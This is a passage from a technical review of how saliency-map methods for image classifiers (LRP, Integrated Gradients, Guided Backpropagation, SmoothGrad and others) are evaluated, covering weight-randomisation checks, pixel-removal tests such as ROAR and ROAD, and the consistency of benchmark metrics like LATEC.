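Binder and colleagues separately argue that some of the high similarity between maps before and after randomisation is correct. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers, still trained, and $g$ the upper ones, now random. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, then neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map therefore has to give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

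One experiment tested VGG-16 with a composite that uses LRP-γ in the convolutional layers. When all layers above layer 12 had random weights, the contours of a fish, a face and a golf flagstick still stood out, for five different sets of random weights. The surface of a lake, skin and grass still received little relevance. These flat areas already had low relevance in explanations of layer 12's activations alone, without any upper layers.

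Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Take a group $L$ of large activations, each at least $K$ times as large as any in a group $S$ of small ones, and give them all random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

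For example, suppose the top 5% of activations in a layer are at least ten times as large as any in the bottom half. Although the bottom half has ten times as many units, the probability that its total contribution exceeds that of the top 5% is at most 0.10. For the average contribution per unit, which better matches how bright a region looks, the limit is 0.01. Binder and colleagues also found low probabilities using measured activations from three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0).

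Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, because the skip connection carried the signal around the random layer. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the output had hardly changed either. This objection applies to single-layer randomisation but not to the cascade, which randomises the logit layer first, because no skip connection goes around that layer.

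The argument about activations convincingly explains partial similarity, such as why a good map might keep the outline of the fish when the upper layers are random. But it doesn't establish how much similarity is correct, or explain why two maps should be almost identical when the logit they explain has lost its meaning. Even if the same features are active, random weights now determine which of them count for the class and which count against it.

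Binder et al. and Sixt et al. saw much the same thing in composite LRP on VGG-16 when the upper layers were randomised: the contours stayed, but their weighting changed. Binder et al. take the persistent contours as a sign that LRP is faithful to the lower layers, which are still trained, while Sixt et al. see them as a leftover of the convergence in those layers. Randomising the upper layers can't show which reading is right, because both predict the same maps. Binder et al. add that Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of LRP rank above the gradient in an occlusion test.

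### Proposed repairs

These objections suggest several fixes. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly leave out the pixels that equal the baseline and show positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing each map with a version that lacks the input factor, to see how much of the map's structure comes from the image.

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring the change only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and removing the part of a map that passes through skip connections. They concede that this would be hard to define formally and would differ between architectures, so the test would lose its generality. They also scale each map by its root mean square, which uses all the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues had divided each map by its largest absolute value, which depends on a single pixel and varies a lot.

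*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a later paper by Anna Hedström and colleagues, proposes two versions of the test. One averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing, which reduces the advantage that speckled maps have in the test. However, it then tests a smoothed version of the method rather than the original, much as SmoothGrad describes a blurred network. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing maps directly.

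Measuring complexity avoids the problem with SSIM but could introduce another. Guided Backpropagation returns nearly the whole photograph when all the weights are random, and leaves out much of the background when they are trained. Randomising the weights could therefore make its maps more complex, and the method could pass the test even though its maps barely depend on the upper layers.

The cosine test by Sixt and colleagues and the comparison of maps for two classes both use the trained weights unchanged. They therefore don't involve explaining an implausible network, the part of weight randomisation that Binder and colleagues find hardest to justify. But both tests still need a measure of similarity, and noise lowers the measured similarity here too.

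### What a pass and a failure each license

If a map stays almost identical, apart from its overall scale and sign, after the last layer's weights are randomised, it doesn't contain the information that layer adds, so it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule produce such maps on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They are therefore unsuitable for finding errors in how a classifier separates two breeds of dog. They may still show which edges and textures the lower layers respond to, since their maps do depend on those layers' weights.

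Moderate similarity between the maps before and after randomisation isn't a failure, and no one has established how much similarity would be. An SSIM of 0.5 may come from multiplication by the input image, from features that are still active, or from a method that is partly insensitive to the weights. Results from randomising a single layer need particular care in networks with skip connections, where it is worth first checking whether the logits changed.

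Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights that were randomised. A map of pure noise that changes with every set of weights would pass with an excellent score. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a yes-or-no check but not as a way to rank the methods that pass it. If a gradient map has an SSIM of 0.1 and a composite LRP map has 0.4, these scores don't show that the gradient map is more faithful.

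## Do the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction?

The answer depends on how researchers remove the pixels and whether they retrain the network afterwards. In the first large pixel-removal test, LRP did better than DeconvNet and the gradient. In a later test with retraining, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. In a third test, a SmoothGrad variant went from last place to first when the removed pixels were filled in differently.

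### Removing pixels in order

A pixel-removal test ranks the pixels by score, replaces them in that order with something uninformative, and records the network's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced first and hardly change when the lowest-scoring ones are. The insertion test that Li and colleagues used starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the original pixels back, highest score first.

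In the two-input network, logit A is 1 for the input (2, 1). Gradient × input gives the scores (−2, 3), so the test sets $x_2$ to zero first, and the logit falls to −2. The z+ rule gives the scores (0.67, 0.33), so the test sets $x_1$ to zero first, and the logit rises to 2. The logit is 0 once both inputs are zero.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, reduce such a run to one number, the average fall in the class score $f$ over all steps:

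$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. The researchers also average over all the images. In the example, the result is $(0 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1.33$ for gradient × input and $(0 - 1 + 1)/3 = 0$ for the z+ rule.

### LRP, DeconvNet and the gradient

Samek's group used 5040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, one after another, with random values, which changed 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to even out the effect of the random values.

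LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by DeconvNet and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. The researchers suggest that this is because the classifier was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 images lay outside its training data, where its derivatives may mean little.

All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. The result is also weaker evidence about modified backpropagation than it seems. One of the LRP versions that beat the plain gradient and DeconvNet was LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which in a ReLU network is close to gradient × input, apart from its treatment of biases. Part of LRP's lead may therefore come from multiplying by the image, or from keeping the signs. For the gradient, the researchers combined the three colour channels in a way that discards signs, so a pixel whose removal raises the class score could rank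 as high as one whose removal lowers it.

They also favour LRP's maps for compressing well. LRP's ImageNet maps averaged 154 KB, against 164 KB for DeconvNet and 177 KB for the gradient. But compressing well doesn't show that a map highlights the pixels that matter to the prediction, since a blank map would compress even better.

### Do the scores add up?

AOPC uses only the order of the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test of the scores themselves, called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ input values, the scores in the set sum to the fall in the output when all $n$ values become zero:

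$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[T = 0]}) \quad \text{for every set } T \text{ of } n \text{ values}$$

When $n$ is the total number of input values, this is completeness with a zero baseline. For logit A, gradient × input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give (−2, 3), with these results:

| Set to zero | Fall in logit A | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −1 | −2 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 3 |
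| both | 1 | 1 |

The scores pass for $n = 2$ but fail for $n = 1$, because the effect of removing $x_1$ depends on whether $x_2$ is still there. Ancona's group proved that none of these methods satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per input value can't describe how the values interact.

They therefore measured how close each method comes to satisfying it. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets and calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset, on networks for handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

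Simple occlusion, used as a comparison for these methods, sets one value at a time to zero, so it satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When $n$ values were removed together, the correlation between their summed occlusion scores and the change in output fell steadily as $n$ grew. Integrated Gradients better predicted the effect of removing many values together. LRP-ε failed with sigmoid and softplus units. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a score wrong.

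Integrated Gradients did less well in later comparisons with methods that mark broad regions. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues ran Sensitivity-n on VGG-16 with 1000 ImageNet images. Integrated Gradients had a relatively low correlation and Grad-CAM a high one. Integrated Gradients also scored low when the researchers deleted pixels from 2000 images or inserted them into blank ones.

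### Damage from the replacement itself

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted pixel-removal tests because a damaged image looks unlike the training data, which may itself lower the class score. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

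They also built a small dataset in which the correct ranking of features is known. Each example has 16 features. The first four contain a signal that determines the label, and all 16 contain different amounts of a shared random disturbance, plus a little noise of their own. They fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

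Hooker's group are only partly right to treat the early fall as misleading, because the fitted model does use the other 12 features. It gives them nonzero weights so that their share of the disturbance cancels the disturbance in the first four. Removing them therefore harms this model's predictions, whereas a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the first four alone. Retraining tests what the task requires rather than what the original model depends on.

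Another response is to keep the original network and remove the least important pixels first. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, chose this order because Srinivas and Fleuret had found that a random ranking does about as well as real saliency maps when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. This suggests that damage to the image itself causes much of the fall in the network's output.

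### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. At each percentage, they trained five ResNet-50 networks from random starting weights and averaged their test accuracy. Lower accuracy meant that the method had better identified the informative pixels.

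They used three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. Neither control uses the network, so a useful saliency method should beat both. The table shows the percentage accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
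|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than both controls. The paper says they did worse than random at every level of removal, but its own figures show Guided Backpropagation doing slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed.

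Plain SmoothGrad did worse still. With the 90% of pixels it chose removed, new networks reached 65.02% accuracy on Birdsnap and 83.14% on Food 101, within two points of their accuracy on undamaged images. SmoothGrad did help when it averaged Guided Backpropagation maps instead of gradients. This lowered Birdsnap accuracy from 59.76% with Guided Backpropagation alone to 47.71%, which is still higher than when random pixels are removed.

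SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the same noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, far outperformed the rest. They also worked with the other two methods as a base. On Birdsnap, both did best with Guided Backpropagation, where accuracy fell to about 5%.

Hooker and colleagues didn't test LRP, and they warn against generalising their results to methods they left out. Khakzar's group tested gradient × input, which also covers LRP-0. They ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap with three training runs per setting. After they removed the highest-ranked half of the pixels, the main features of the object were still visible, and the retrained networks could still recognise it. The same was true for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. These results don't cover the z+ rule or composite LRP, whose maps look quite different.

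### Why squaring helps

Part of the explanation is the sign. Hooker's group ranked the basic methods' scores with their signs, so the 10% of pixels left at the end are those with the most negative scores, not those with scores near zero. A strongly negative gradient can also lie on the object. The paper's supplement includes the opposite experiment, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. Putting the two side by side for Birdsnap shows how well new networks did with only 10% of the pixels, taken from either end of the ranking:

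| Ranking | Highest 10% kept | Lowest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 |

For the first three saliency methods, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels are almost equally useful, and both are far more useful than random pixels. Squaring the scores moves strongly negative ones to the top, leaving only pixels with scores near zero at the bottom.

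But the sign explains only a small part of the improvement. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of a single map, without averaging over noisy copies, the three basic methods became only slightly better than random. The largest gain they report is 8.43 percentage points, for Guided Backpropagation with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were better by tens of points.

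The remaining difference probably comes from where the removed pixels lie. Hooker's group noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the reason to future research. A single squared map may still be speckled, with low scores between the high ones, and averaging squares may fill these gaps because squares can't cancel.

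Gaps in a map matter because neighbouring pixels are so similar. If a map marks only every second pixel of a bird's wing for removal, a new network can still recognise the wing. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with their own method, which produces fine-grained maps. Smoothing the maps improved their ROAR result to a level similar to Grad-CAM's. In the same experiment, networks retrained after removal by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. So ROAR favours maps that cover a region completely, and it can give a poor score to a map that correctly marks a few decisive pixels.

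### A different network

A saliency map explains one trained network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks trained on images without the highlighted pixels. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark that appears in all the horse pictures. A faithful map highlights the watermark. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns to recognise the horse itself. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score even though it correctly identified what the first network relied on.

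Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks differ from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or the same information may exist elsewhere in the image, as in the horse example. They hope to detect such duplicates by removing more and more pixels until accuracy drops sharply. A good ROAR result is therefore stronger evidence than a bad one. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, which shows that they find information the task needs. Integrated Gradients did badly, but its maps may still represent the network accurately.

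### When the hole reveals the class

The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a network has to predict whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map marks the object. ROAR replaces the object with a flat patch, and the retrained network learns to predict "left" whenever the patch is on the left. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

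They describe the problem in terms of mutual information, $I(A; B)$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is what a new network can learn about the class, and it limits the accuracy that ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third offsets the second, but only to the extent that the mask is hard to see in the altered image. If all the removed pixels have the same colour, the mask is visible and the third term is zero. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain no information and the mask contains one bit, which is enough to classify every image correctly.

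To test how much class information real masks contain, Rong's group trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A plausible reason is that each map explains a particular class, so the mask contains some information about the original network's prediction.

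This leak can only raise accuracy, so it makes a method look worse when the test removes the most important pixels and better when it removes the least important ones. With SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, accuracy is close to that on full images whether the test removes pixels from the top or the bottom of the ranking. This is consistent with the leak, although the signs could also produce it.

### ROAD

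To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the exact averages. A small network that could detect flat-coloured replacements almost without error made many more mistakes on these noisy averages.

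The new filling changed the ranking. The table shows the order of Integrated Gradients and its three noisy variants on CIFAR-10, with retraining.

| Place | Flat colour, most important first | Flat colour, least important first | Noisy averages, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |
| 2 | VarGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| 3 | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad-Squared |
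| 4 | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | VarGrad |

SmoothGrad moves from last to first, and the two variants that did so well in ROAR come last. The filling can't fully explain the difference from Hooker's results, because even with a flat colour and retraining, plain Integrated Gradients came first on CIFAR-10, whereas it was far behind SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on the three larger datasets. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and the network was also different.

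Rong's group then compared the rankings of eight methods, the four above and versions of them based on Guided Backpropagation. When a flat colour replaced the removed pixels, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01. With noisy averages, it was 0.61. Retraining also mattered less with noisy averages. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with a flat colour.

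They therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3903 with ROAR. Because ROAD uses the original network, it also avoids the horse problem. In the final ranking, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients was again among the best and plain Guided Backpropagation did badly. The paper inconsistently lists VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation among both the best and the worst. It doesn't test LRP.

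ROAD's consistency is an advantage, but two removal orders can agree and both be wrong. The network that tried to spot the replaced pixels was tested on pixels scattered at random, which may be harder to detect than those a saliency map selects. If the removed pixels cover a whole object, the averages that replace them form a blurred patch whose outline could still reveal the class. Averaging neighbours makes sense only where neighbours resemble each other, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this restricts ROAD to images.

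## Why do visual inspection and the metrics disagree?

Visual inspection and the metrics disagree because they depend on different properties of a saliency map. A viewer notices whether the lines are clean and fit the object. A weight-randomisation test measures whether the map depends on the network's upper layers, and a pixel-removal test measures whether the marked pixels affect the output. A map can do well on one of these and badly on another, and small changes in how researchers run a test can reverse the resulting ranking.

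### Opposite rankings on the same networks

Binder and colleagues ran a randomisation test and an occlusion test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1000 images of ImageNet's validation set. The randomisation test was the usual cascade from the top layer down, scored by SSIM. For the occlusion test, they kept the trained network and made a copy of each image with a blur 15 pixels wide. They then took the 30 square regions with the highest average score, replaced them one by one with the same regions of the blurred copy, and recorded how far the network's softmax score fell. The squares were 15 pixels wide in one version and 8 in another, so together they covered at most 13% or 4% of a 224 × 224 image.

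Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but substantially better than all three in the occlusion test. The paper plots the scores as curves and doesn't list them, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The occlusion test is a variant of one that Samek and colleagues had used earlier, in which LRP did better than the gradient. LRP's inventors made up most of the group both times, so they had an interest in the outcome. Been Kim had a similar interest in the randomisation test, which SmoothGrad passed, having co-written both the paper that introduced the test and the SmoothGrad paper. But Kim also co-wrote the ROAR paper, in which plain SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking.

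The LRP versions in the comparison also include one that is close to gradient × input. It sets β separately for each neuron. If $P$ is the sum of the neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the size of its negative ones, the rule requires $\beta/(1+\beta) = N/P$, and therefore

$$\beta = \frac{N}{P - N}$$

(The paper's solution mistakenly has $P + N$ in the denominator.) With $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, each input receives its contribution divided by $P - N$, which is LRP-0 without the bias. Binder and colleagues cap β at 3, so the rule differs from LRP-0 only where negative contributions cancel more than three quarters of the positive ones. In a ReLU network, any advantage of this version over gradient × input must come from those neurons or from the biases.

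One proposed explanation for the gap between the two tests is that speckle lowers SSIM and strong features stay active when the upper layers are randomised. Another likely reason is that, in photographs with one main object, blurring the regions a map marks lowers the predicted class's score even if the map is the same for every class. The occlusion test therefore hardly penalises a lack of class sensitivity, whereas randomising the last layer exposes it.

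The blur may also help the modified-backpropagation methods. It keeps a region's colours but removes its texture, so it alters the texture and edges that Guided Backpropagation and many LRP rules mark far more than it alters a clear sky. An edge detector would be a useful control because it would also pick the regions that the blur changes most, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The two results are compatible because Guided Backpropagation can show fairly well which regions have texture the network needs, yet contain almost no information about why the network chose one class over another. Binder and colleagues concede that a partly blurred image is implausible too, and that other replacements would give different measurements. They trust occlusion more because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

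### What viewers respond to

People tend to prefer maps with contours, and in two studies the look of the maps helped researchers decide which methods to test. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) piloted LRP and LIME, which scores whole patches of an image. Most pilot participants preferred LRP because it showed the contours of objects, which was one reason the main experiment used only LRP. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) dropped the gradient and Integrated Gradients after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful to people.

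Viewers, like localisation tests, rate a map highly if it marks the object, even when the network relies on something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias. The same problem arises with text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises papers that argue for a method by showing that its scores match a human reading. In the review fragment "used to be my favorite", for example, a reader sees that "used to be" reverses the meaning of "favorite", but a classifier may have reached its answer some other way.

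Viewers can also underrate a speckled map. Suppose object pixels have a mean score of 1.5 and background pixels a mean of 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 3 in each pixel. A randomly chosen object pixel then scores higher than a random background pixel only 55% of the time, and the map looks like static. But averaging over a 15 × 15 square makes the noise 15 times smaller, so a square on the object has a higher average than one on the background 96% of the time. A smooth map with the same averages would rank the squares almost identically, even though the two maps look very different and have a low SSIM. Speckle alone therefore can't explain why the gradient did badly in the occlusion test, which averages scores over squares.

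SSIM values also don't match what people see in saliency maps. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) took a fixed threshold for the randomisation test from a study in which people compared low-resolution and high-resolution images. On that scale, an SSIM of at least 0.99 means excellent similarity, 0.88 to 0.95 fair, 0.5 to 0.88 poor, and below 0.5 bad. They count a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99.

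Counting a method as sensitive whenever the SSIM falls below 0.99 is far too lenient. Even if a map's pattern ignores the weights, fresh noise with about a tenth of the pattern's standard deviation lowers the SSIM below that threshold. The scale also comes from photographs, where a low SSIM means visible damage. But Sriram and Conati note that Integrated Gradients maps can still show the image after randomisation and score as dissimilar.

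Visual inspection and the metrics disagree most clearly about simplicity. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* presents LATEC, a benchmark with three measures of a map's complexity. All three treat the map as a list of separate pixel scores, so a compact patch of 400 bright pixels counts as just as complex as 400 bright pixels scattered over the whole image, though anyone would call the patch simpler. On images, LRP ranked as the simplest of 17 methods on all three measures, while Grad-CAM's broad patches ranked among the more complex maps. The paper questions this result and recommends new measures or studies with people.

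### Signs, colours and the order of removal

Changing the details of a single test can change how the methods rank. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using one small convolutional network without bias terms that classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy. They compared the absolute gradient, gradient × input (equivalent to LRP-ε in this network), Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose rules include z+, and DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT. They used a Sobel edge detector as a control.

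One experiment removed up to 100 of the 1024 pixels in each of the 10,000 test images and measured the average fall in the class probability. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, gradient × input caused the largest fall if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did if they were replaced with random colours. The gradient matched Deep Taylor Decomposition with the average colour and beat it with random colours.

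Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the ranking. Gradient × input did worst on this test of faithfulness, and Deep Taylor Decomposition and the edge detector did best, even though the edge detector contains no information about the network.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. One is that whether an edge survives depends on the replacement colour. Painting the pixels along an edge in the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it in place, so a map that marks edges gains little when its highest-scoring pixels are replaced first. The same map does well when its lowest-scoring pixels are replaced first, because they are in flat areas, where the average colour removes little information. Random colours break up edges, and the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition both improved with them.

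The other reason is that gradient × input and DeepSHAP produce signed scores. Their lowest scores are strongly negative, so removing the lowest first means removing evidence against the class. This should raise the class probability, but 59% of the test images already had a probability above 0.99. With two classes, a logit difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993. Raising the difference by 3 adds only 0.006 to the probability, while lowering it by 3 subtracts 0.11. The test can therefore detect the damage to the image but hardly any benefit from removing contrary evidence. Among the 1600 images with a probability of at most 0.8, the methods with negative scores did better than a random order, as they should.

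A method's treatment of signs can therefore determine its rank, regardless of how good its scores are. The absolute gradient has no negative scores, so this problem doesn't affect it. LATEC avoids the problem by setting negative scores to zero, which makes methods easier to compare but discards half the output of gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0. For logit A of the two-input network, the scores (−2, 3) would become (0, 3).

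The size of the removed patch also affects a method's rank. LATEC includes occlusion, which covers one region at a time and scores it by the change in output. Occlusion ranked third of 17 when the test replaced square patches, but 12th when the test restored single pixels to a blurred image and 16th when it blackened single pixels. Replacing patches is nearly the same operation as occlusion, so the test and the method agree.

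### How consistent are the metrics?

Tomsett and colleagues had no correct map to check the metrics against, so they used methods from psychological testing to check whether the metrics give consistent results. Consistency is necessary for a valid metric but not sufficient, since a metric can be consistently wrong.

Their first check was whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

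$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means rankings that agree no more than chance. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, whose place was the most predictable. Without it, the highest was 0.37, and when random colours replaced the highest-scoring pixels, no value exceeded 0.13. Knowing which method scores best on average therefore says little about which map is best for the next image.

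They also correlated different scores for the same maps. The single-pixel score in the table is the correlation, across the pixels of one image, between their saliency scores and the change in output when each pixel is replaced alone.

| Scores compared | Gradient | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first: average colour and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
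| Highest first and lowest first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Highest first and single pixel | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the two versions of the test remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the replacement colour, yet their correlations are well below 1. In the second row, the correlations should be negative if both tests measure the same quality, because a large fall in the output is good when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and bad when the lowest-scoring ones are. The positive values suggest that the output falls easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed.

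This affects another of the checks, which *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also adopts. The check counts a metric as reliable if images that score high with one saliency method also score high with the others. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, the average correlation between methods, excluding the edge detector, was 0.47 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel score. But images that are easily damaged would produce such a correlation even if the metric measured nothing about the maps.

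Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one set of tiny images. They say their results show that metrics can be unreliable, but they don't claim that metrics always are.

### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

LATEC is a much broader study. For images, it uses ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs, with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and one transformer. Of its 20 metrics, 11 are meant to measure faithfulness, 6 robustness to small changes in the input, and 3 complexity. The table shows how five methods ranked among the 17 on three of the faithfulness metrics. The last column gives their ranks among 14 methods when LATEC averages all the faithfulness metrics over the two convolutional networks only.

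| Method | Blackening pixels | Inserting pixels | ROAD | All faithfulness metrics, convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9 | 15 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Gradient × input | 7 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 10 | 17 | 8.5 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 16 | 11.5 |

Guided Backpropagation came second when the test turned its top pixels black and last when ROAD filled them in from their neighbours. Both tests remove the pixels that the map ranks highest, so the difference in rank comes mostly from how they replace those pixels. This is probably because Guided Backpropagation's maps consist of thin lines. Black lines across an object badly damage the image, but averaging the pixels on either side largely repairs it.

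LATEC's results for LRP conflict with those of Binder and colleagues. On convolutional networks in LATEC, LRP tied with the plain gradient, well behind Integrated Gradients. In the LATEC test most like theirs, which replaces square patches with random colours, Integrated Gradients ranked 6th and LRP 15th, although these ranks also include results on the transformer, where LRP did badly. Both studies used ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, but they differ in what they replace image content with, which LRP rules they use and how they treat negative scores. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

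LRP came first on one faithfulness metric, sufficiency, which measures how often images with similar maps have the same predicted class. This result means little because, according to the benchmark paper, a sample of 50 or 100 images from ImageNet's 1000 classes will almost never contain several with the same label.

The metrics agreed on a method if its ranks under them varied less than random ranks would. For gradient × input and DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27% of cases. For Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, they agreed in a large majority of cases. Expected Gradients also ranked first for faithfulness on the convolutional networks.

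The ranks of Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT rose and fell together across the benchmark. One would expect this, because the three methods give identical maps in a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero, although the benchmark paper describes the result as interesting because the methods work differently.

The metrics also fall into groups. Metrics that change pixels step by step rank methods similarly to one another, as do metrics that correlate scores with the output. An average over all 11 metrics therefore counts some ideas several times. ROAD, which was designed to correct a fault in the first group, was even negatively correlated with it. The benchmark paper recommends reporting the spread of the ranks alongside their average, which at least shows where the metrics conflict.

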